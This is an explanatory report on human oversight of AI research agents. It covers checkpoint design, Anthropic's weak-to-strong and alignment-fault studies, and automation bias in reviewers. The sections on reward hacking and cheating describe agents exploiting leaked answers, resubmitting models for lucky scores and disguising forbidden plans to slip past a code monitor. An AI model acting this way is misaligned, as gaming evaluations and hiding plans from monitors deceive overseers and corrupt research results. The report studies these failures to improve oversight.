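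The system also limits the language model to reasoning and writing. Fixed code, which gives the same answer every time, prepares the data and computes the estimates. In the comparison version, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote its own code for those steps and moved from stage to stage without a person. Zhu and colleagues ran each version 100 times, across four datasets, and three experts graded the output. A run counted as a failure if its final output had at least one critical defect.

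The version without human gates or fixed code failed in 72% of runs, compared with 16% for the version with both. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 failed runs without these controls and 3 with them. The difference was largest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human gates help most when the data least resemble the model's training data, though four datasets are only weak evidence for this.

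Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more projects on two of the datasets to separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code, and so estimate how much of this improvement came from the person.

| Share of runs that failed | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and estimates | 20% | 35% |
| Model writes that code itself | 45% | 70% |

The gates lowered the failure rate by 15 percentage points with the fixed code and 25 without it. The fixed code lowered it by 25 points with the gates and 35 without them. So the code, which needs no human attention once written, seems to have reduced failures somewhat more than the person did. But each condition had only 20 runs, so the difference between 20% and 35% is three runs.

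Zhu and colleagues see a hint in these figures that gates and fixed code reinforce each other. But in percentage points, each reduced failures less when the other was already in place, perhaps because both catch some of the same faults. In proportional terms, the gates did slightly better with the fixed code (43% fewer failures) than without it (36%), so 80 runs don't settle the matter.

A more serious problem is how the study counts stopped projects. When the person at a gate found a flaw and refused to approve the paper, Zhu and colleagues counted the flaw as successfully contained. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad papers from getting out, but by this measure a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero.

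The separate grades show how much difference the rule makes. Of the 100 runs with gates and fixed code, 35 lacked a credible identification strategy, but only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 runs therefore had a flawed design but didn't count as failures, presumably because someone stopped them. The 16% is close to the rate of errors that survived. The rate of errors made was at least 35%, which is still about half the 72% in the other version. At most 65 of the 100 runs could have produced a sound study, compared with 28 without the controls.

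Zhu and colleagues also didn't record how long the people at the gates spent on each decision, or whether two people would have made the same decision, so a team that wanted the same failure rate wouldn't know how much of people's time to set aside.

Another study in quantitative social science, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), also found that it matters who is in charge. It compared how well teams assessed whether research was reproducible. People with AI help did better than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

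### How closely do laboratories direct their agents now?

The companies that build the models have published some figures on this, all self-reported. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index rates work by level of automation. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise it. According to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

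"Leads" does not correspond to any one of the three arrangements. Work is human-directed if a supervisor picks the question and makes the decisions between rounds, as the economist did, even if Claude does everything else. It is agent-led if the supervisor only reads the report at the end. The 26% could include a lot of either kind. It also covers all AI research and development, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

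In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. An intervention might be a change of direction or the repair of a lost connection, but only a change of direction is evidence that agents need a person's judgement. The figure also leaves out tasks that failed, either despite help or because nobody helped.

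Outside the laboratories, people seem to supervise agents more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, which found that 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A single DiscoveryAgent query can take more than ten steps, because the coding agent writes and runs a whole analysis before it replies.

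### Where should the checkpoints go?

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* objects to having people review only at the end, partly because this wastes a researcher's taste and her unwritten knowledge of the field. It adds that errors become harder to trace as a project branches. If a conclusion five rounds deep is wrong, the cause may be a choice that nobody remembers making. It also argues that when people act only as reviewers, their review looks like the slowest part of the process, and removing it becomes the obvious way to speed things up.

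The biology project shows how easily an early choice can escape notice. In the fourth round, the agents needed to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. They grouped genes whose names start with the same letters, so every gene beginning with "CD" went into one family. This grouping makes no biological sense, and it compromised that round's conclusion. The biologist was choosing the hypothesis for every round, but only an audit after the project revealed the mistake. A checkpoint gives a person a chance to catch an error, but she still has to examine the step where it occurred.

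More checkpoints would not necessarily have helped. A researcher with five hours for a project can spend an hour on each of five decisions, or six minutes on each of fifty. In six minutes she can read a summary and click "approve", but she can't open the code and find out how the agents defined a paralog. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how organisations oversee such systems, describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* lists overwhelm and decision fatigue among the ways human guidance can go wrong, and its author already has trouble managing a handful of research agents.

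Approvals can also give people false confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

The amount of human review needed also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. A team that compared only their accuracy would not know that the first would take about a third more of its reviewers' time.

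In DiscoveryAgent, the agents work through each round on their own, and the person directing them makes a decision only when the hypothesis changes. The astronomer who directed one of its projects found that this reduced approval fatigue and left time between rounds to look at the evidence and consult colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of the same trade-off. A researcher has a fixed amount of attention for one block of work. She spends a share *s* of it at a gate for that block, and the rest on keeping an eye on the project in general. In the model, the logarithm of the block's quality is a constant plus

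o(1 − s) − c·n·e^(−g·s)

Here *o* is how productive general oversight is, *g* is how productive the gate is, and *n* is the number of candidate outputs that the agent generates for the block. The number *c* is higher when those candidates are close to each other in quality. The first term is what general oversight adds. The second is the burden of dealing with all the candidates, which shrinks as she spends more time at the gate. The best share is the one where moving a little more attention to the gate gains exactly as much as it loses elsewhere:

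s = ln(c·n·g / o) / g

For example, if *g* and *o* are both 4 and *c* is 2, she should spend 58% of her attention at the gate when the agent generates 5 candidates and 92% when it generates 20. When c·n·g is no larger than *o*, the best share is zero and the block needs no gate. So gates belong where agents produce many options that somebody has to choose between, and routine steps can run without one.

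Nobody has measured these quantities for a real project, and the experiment didn't test the formula because it only switched the gates on or off. In the model, attention at a gate also always helps, which leaves out the possibility that a tired person approves a bad result and makes everyone else more confident in it.

Systems also differ in whether the person makes decisions before or after seeing the results. Zhu and colleagues put their first two gates before the estimates, so the person has to commit to a question and a design before knowing the answer. This prevents her from choosing whichever design gives the most exciting answer. In DiscoveryAgent, the scientist decides after seeing results, because she needs those from the last round to choose what to try next.

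Each suits a different stage of research. Exploration depends on reacting to results, but this also makes it easy to mistake noise for real patterns. The biologist noticed that the agents tended to run many statistical tests and emphasise those that passed. A person who steers towards the most promising result after every round can make this worse. The usual remedy is to stop changing the method at some point and test it on new data. In the astronomy project, Queen and colleagues retrained the chosen models and tested them on a separately built sample of galaxies. About a quarter of the test galaxies had also appeared in the original research data, but excluding them didn't meaningfully change the models' performance.

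For the sycophancy study, this suggests a few long checkpoints at uneven intervals. Before the agents run anything, the researcher would approve the measure and grade twenty replies herself to check the script's grades against her own. She would then let the agents work through all 500 questions without interruption. After seeing the first flip rates, she would read some of the replies and choose the next hypothesis, perhaps that the model changes its answer more often when the user sounds like an expert. After a few such rounds, she would write down the one comparison she cares about, have the agents run it on questions not used in any earlier round, and accept the result, whatever it was.

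## What happens when agents run the whole project?

Anthropic's fellowship programme tried agent-led work twice in 2026, on safety problems that a computer can score. Both times, the agents' best methods scored higher than anything people had produced for the comparison. Those comparisons overstate the agents' advantage, and some of the gains shrank or vanished when the researchers tried the methods elsewhere. For research questions without a score, the closest evidence comes from two projects, and both went badly.

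### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, using feedback that is often wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem, with a weak model standing in for the people. The weak model labels training examples, getting many of them wrong, and a stronger model trains on those labels. If the stronger model learns to copy the labels exactly, it ends up no better than the weak model. The aim is to find a training method that lets it do better.

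Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had four billion. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

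The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example, those scores would mean 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

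Each agent had its own workspace. All nine shared a forum, a store of code and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. Nobody told the agents which steps to follow. During development the researchers had tried a fixed workflow, but it gave worse results because agents rushed into full experiments when a small test could have shown that the idea wouldn't work.

The agents did get one kind of help, a different and deliberately vague starting direction for each, such as using tools that look inside the model. A second team without these directions soon converged on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, that team still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

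One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by comparing the label with the student's guess before training. It then trains the student on the corrected labels. This method reached 0.78.

The two researchers were tuning other people's methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers also worked only about 112 hours in total, assuming eight-hour days. So the experiment is good evidence that agents can make fast progress on this problem, but we can't infer much from it about how people would have done with the same freedom and the same number of attempts.

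### Would the methods work anywhere else?

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answers, which made the teacher's labels irrelevant. Others retrained the same method many times and kept the version that happened to score highest, or used the server's scores to work out hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Limiting how often agents could request a score helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten requests over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries.

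Even without tricks, the 0.97 result is hard to interpret because the agents could score their methods as often as they liked. A held-out test is one that the researcher or agent never sees while developing a method. Here the agents never saw the correct labels, but they could change a method, check its new score and change it again. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were in effect using the test data to choose between methods.

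They therefore tested two of the methods on new subjects, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the best result from a method tuned by people. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

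Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the production systems Anthropic uses to train its released models, but it gained only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report says it was the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues give no production result for the method that scored 0.97.

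Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's own judgement because they asked it to pick A or B without reasoning first. They may be right, and a single attempt can't settle the question. But the result with the larger model is consistent with the result on code. These methods depend on features of the models and data on which the agents found them, and the PGR doesn't show this dependence.

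### Ten faults and a stricter setup

The August study added safeguards against several of these problems. Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, and small open models that clearly showed them. The table shows what share of the gap the agents' winning method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
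|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked neutrally | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
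| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief | 26% |

Each figure is the geometric mean of three to five test results (the nth root of the product of n results). If a method closes 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is about 35% but the geometric mean is 22%. If a method closes none of the gap on one test, its overall score is zero. Using the geometric mean partly explains the low figure for sycophancy, where the winning method closed 68% of the gap on one test and 33% on another, but a third result lowered the score.

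The agents worked in a loop:

1. Four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the literature on the fault and write a shared survey, with a recipe for each published method.
2. Five research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 start work in parallel. Their briefing names the fault, the tests, the untrained model's scores and the rules, but shows no test questions.
3. A research agent chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before training anything. The paper gives the reasoning, the data and the settings, but no results.
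4. One monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or learns from a stronger model. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in anything important.
5. The agent trains the model for about half an hour.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes on a leaderboard that all five agents can read.
7. The agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

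Once the paper passes step 4, nobody can change it, and the result appears next to the original text. This prevents an agent from inventing a better explanation after seeing the score, or quietly redefining what it was testing. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason. Someone could still choose the best of 150 such papers afterwards, so readers also need to know how many there were, which the leaderboard records.

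The monitor that approves the code is Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it checks. If the monitor and the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the monitor will miss some of the errors that matter most.

The agents mostly refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents proceed only with methods that a judge model rated as novel. Benchmark scores held up or improved, but in separate conversations with the trained models, the novel method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

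### Tests the agents never saw

For each fault, Chen and colleagues held out one test. The agents were never told its name or their scores on it, and its files belonged to a separate user account that they had no permission to read. On all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this test. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. The one for power seeking used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already been scored on, while the one for prompt injection used a different kind of task.

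The team also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test, and has a judge rate the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The winning methods were safer than the untrained models on almost every fault, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri is the cleaner of the two tests because Chen and colleagues hadn't used it to select anything. They had used the held-out test to decide which methods to audit, picking the leading method with the best score.

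Good generalisation depended on scoring each method on several tests at once. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a later version of the paper, describes a side experiment on prompt injection in which agents worked on only one test. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and on a third it did worse than no training. People had chosen all of these tests after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate test, so the agents' success depended on that human work.

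### Did the agents beat 28 researchers?

The 28 safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat that idea. They took 8.6 hours on average on the four faults where at least one human idea had worked without damaging the model's general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

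In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and six human researchers closed 20%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the agents' figure includes only the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure includes every proposal. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

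Those two methods also had the same core, which was training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that were identical except that a planted statement was true in one and false in the other. This was meant to stop the model from learning to contradict whatever it was told.

Refinements like that usually come from seeing what went wrong the first time. The human researchers had up to eight hours for each proposal but never saw a score, and their best proposal for deception described its settings as starting values to tune. The agents had around 150 scored attempts at most faults. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison for this reason.

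The agents' figure is also biased upwards because it is the best of many noisy scores. Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that all close exactly 50% of the gap, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average score will be close to 50%, but the highest will be about 58% by chance alone.

People had far fewer chances to be lucky, with about four ideas per fault, and the team trained each idea three times. If averaging those runs cuts the typical error from 3 points to 1.7, the best of the four ideas would score about 52%, and the agents would appear to win by six points even though every method was equally good. The 3-point error is invented for the example, and real methods differ in quality, which makes the effect smaller. Luck could easily create or exaggerate a small lead, but it can't explain one of fifty points.

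The remedy is to retest the winner on new data, where its earlier luck gives it no advantage. Chen and colleagues did that when they compared the agents' methods with untrained models. But they compared the agents with people on the tests that the agents had been trying to improve on. Comparing the best human idea with the best agent method on held-out data would be more informative.

Some audits of methods further down the leaderboard suggest that the agents' lead may matter less than it appears. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives Petri scores for four methods on each of two faults (lower is safer):

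| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method was no safer on deception than a middling one. There may have been nothing more to learn from the tests, or models this small may already have been about as safe as they could get. Eight methods are too few to tell, and Chen and colleagues present the pattern as an open question. If the pattern holds more widely, the second half of the agents' progress added very little safety.

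### What did the training damage?

The evaluator also checked general abilities, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. It used 300 multiple-choice questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions that a program can verify. For each test, it compared the 95% confidence intervals for the model's scores before and after training. It disqualified the method only if the new interval lay entirely below the old one.

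That rule is lenient with 200 prompts. If a model follows its instructions on 70% of prompts, the interval extends six or seven points either way, so the score can fall by about 13 points before the intervals separate. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following fell on all ten faults. On five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, and the methods for those five all passed.

Any one of those falls could be chance. But if training had no effect, scores would rise about as often as they fell, and they would fall in all of ten independent tests only about one time in a thousand. The loss is probably real, although these ten tests weren't fully independent, because some faults shared the same untrained model.

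The evaluator could have used a more sensitive check with the same data. It gave the model the same 200 prompts before and after training, so it could have compared how many prompts the model newly failed with how many it newly passed. No version of the check would detect damage to abilities outside the three tests, such as writing code or speaking other languages.

A lenient check does more harm in a long search, because the agents keep the highest-scoring method that passes, and that method often only just passes. In a separate week-long run, agents worked on ten safety problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, with a limit on how much the model could refuse harmless requests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that the best permitted method scored 21.6 and barely passed. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but it made the model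 refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

That later version also corrects the paper's title, which was originally *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that people already know how to measure. The first abstract described the methods as working "while preserving general capability". The later one changes this to "largely preserving" and calls the researchers' methods "one-shot".

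Chen and colleagues originally wrote that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The later version says only that evaluations specified in advance decide this, which is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks. The main results are the same in both versions, but a reader who knows only the first title would come away with too strong a conclusion.

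### How often did the agents cheat?

After each run, Claude models read the full traces, including the agents' written reasoning, and looked for cheating. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent had built training data that imitated a test, and in eight, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approves the code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission, and none became a reported method.

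Banning resubmission makes sense, but an agent can follow the rules by submitting five trivial variations of a model and benefit from luck just as much as one that cheats by submitting the same model five times.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude models did the research, flagged the suspicious traces and confirmed the cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. People could better estimate the true rate by closely reading some of the 1,562 traces that the monitor passed.

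### Can a weaker model help to train a stronger one?

The agents in the main experiment were far more capable than the models they trained. But a developer would want help with its newest model, which may be stronger than any agent available to work on it. Chen and colleagues tested this situation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to improve. Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index (158 to 156). The early version had received some initial safety-related training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release.

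The agent could create training data but not invent new training methods, and it had to work on all ten faults together. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of it.

Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the agent only had to reduce ten measured faults, and it spent 60 hours raising its score on the kind of audit used for the comparison. Production training also has to address faults that the audit doesn't cover. The team didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks. Still, this result on a large model is more encouraging than the half-point gain in April, though the two studies addressed different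 problems.

### Projects without a score

Both Anthropic experiments depended on getting a score quickly. In the August experiment, an agent could be wrong 149 times out of 150 and still succeed, because each failure took about half an hour of training and showed up as a low score. Anthropic suggests that the volume of attempts might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. That is plausible when there is a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

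*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies of research without such a score. The agents were given research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August study, and did all of the engineering. The original authors rejected the results of both projects. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the problem doesn't seem to be specific to Claude.

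Two projects are a small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question, though they are also the people most likely to notice what is wrong with it. Since the agents could do the engineering, the weakness was probably in less well-defined steps, such as deciding which experiment would answer the question or interpreting the results.

When agents went wrong on the scored tasks, another test could usually expose the problem. Testing on new data showed that a method worked only on some subjects, and testing with plain instructions showed that the model had become worse at following them. An open-ended project may have no such test, so a person may have to find the problem by examining the work.

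Plenty of safety research falls between these two kinds of project. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Testing each idea would then take days, so an agent that now tries hundreds of ideas could try only a few.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that looks compelling but contains a serious error that nobody notices. The authors who reviewed the two rejected projects did notice problems, but they had already written papers on the same questions. A safety team that asks agents to investigate something new won't have a reviewer who has already done the work.

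## Why do reviewers accept wrong results from AI?

People who review the work of a machine that is usually right tend to check too little of it, and they miss faults even in the parts they check. The evidence comes from studies involving flight simulators, X-ray images, medicine and web-browsing agents. Nobody seems to have run the same experiments on reviewers of safety research, so it is partly guesswork how strongly the findings apply to them.

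### Wrong answers and missing alarms

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. If the researcher in the sycophancy study copies a false flip rate into her paper, she has acted on a wrong output, which human-factors researchers call an error of commission. If she misses the Sydney bug because the agent reported no grading problems, she has made an error of omission.

Research agents give people many chances to make errors of omission. For example, language models now invent fewer references because they can search the web. But Lotz and Wenzel (2026) write in *Research with AI Agents* that models still cite real sources that are on the right topic but don't support the claim. They cite a finding that this affects roughly a quarter to a half of citations by current models with web search. Such a citation looks like any other, so a reviewer finds the fault only by opening the source.

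In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake in a simulated control room. An automated aid diagnosed problems correctly several times in a row, then without warning gave some participants a wrong diagnosis and others no diagnosis. Both failures did harm, but the wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy much more.

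The participants who got no diagnosis could see that it was missing. A reviewer who reads "no problems found" can't tell whether the agent looked carefully or overlooked something, so an unreported problem may do more harm in an agent's report than a missing diagnosis did in that experiment.

### Why do people stop checking?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both mistakes and explained them largely by attention. People have limited attention and must divide it between the automated system and their other tasks.

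Suppose the researcher has three other projects. In the first week she spends an hour a day opening the replies behind every report from her agents, and she finds nothing wrong. Her other projects need the time, so in the second week she opens half of the replies, and by the fourth she reads only the summaries. She now finds no faults because she isn't looking, but the agents' record seems to her even better than before.

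Heavy workloads and a system's past reliability both make reviewers more likely to accept wrong results. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, they caught nearly all of the failures.

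According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency (monitoring a system less than it needs) affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Some people look at information that contradicts the system without taking it in, and still follow the system. A log entry for opening the right file therefore isn't proof that a reviewer checked it.

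### Why are rare faults harder to catch?

Even reviewers who check everything miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

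One reason is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they say something is there. In follow-up experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people could tell a tool from clutter just as well when tools were rare, but were more reluctant to report one.

Radiologists show the effect too. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported adding 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same X-rays in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

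This is why reviewers may check a more reliable agent's work less well. The table applies the miss rates from the 2005 experiment to 1,000 reports, for illustration only.

| Share of reports with a fault | Faulty reports | Share missed | Faulty reports that survive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

As the agent improves, it makes 50 times fewer errors, but the reviewer catches 70% of them instead of 93%, so the number of faulty reports that get through falls only about 12-fold. If the team then asks for 12 times as many reports because the agent has become more reliable, about as many faulty ones get through as at the start.

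Nobody has measured these rates for research review, which is a different task. People searching for a hammer know what it looks like, but a fault in an experiment can take a form the reviewer has never seen. A reviewer can also reason about what an experiment should contain, which someone searching a suitcase cannot do. But the effect also appears when people read text. In a simulated office job that Sawyer and Hancock described in 2018, malicious emails were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common.

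### What do reviewers miss in an agent's record?

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiments on agents' work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each of their three studies had 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its users can read a trace with the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

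In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, participants and the agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

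In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, although the basket held two.

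Many participants found the trace too long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" design described the answer and the process in a short text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether finished answers were right.

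| Display | Right judgement when the agent was wrong | Right judgement when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with its own tasks, so easier questions could explain part of the difference. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements (9 out of 23 against 15 out of 23). The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed a sensible sequence of steps, but it didn't show that the agent had carried out one of them badly.

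The third study compared the old and new displays, with 12 new participants and outputs from a newer model (GPT-5). The old display showed the ordinary trace. The new one added the specification, linked each item to the relevant part of the trace, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Each participant judged four outputs with each display, two right and two wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per task.

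Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When participants spotted an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. When they accepted a wrong output, their confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. With so few people these estimates are rough, and the interval for the time saving includes zero.

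The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs (54%) and accepted the other 11, whichever display they used. The new display led to two more correct judgements, both on correct outputs that participants had rejected with the old one. It also made participants more confident in their mistakes.

The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick next to it. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Code reviewers may do something similar. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor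 problems but not of serious ones.

Half of the outputs in the third study were wrong, and the participants knew that their job was to find errors. They could also do the task themselves in the browser, and many did. All of these conditions are worse for a researcher who reviews mostly correct reports on a busy afternoon, although she may know her subject far better than the participants knew aquarium prices.

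### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial that tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical resources and were free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT.

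Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in then scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
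| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases where the advice was good. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the average loss in the other three must have been about twice as large, or 28 points in the reasoning score.

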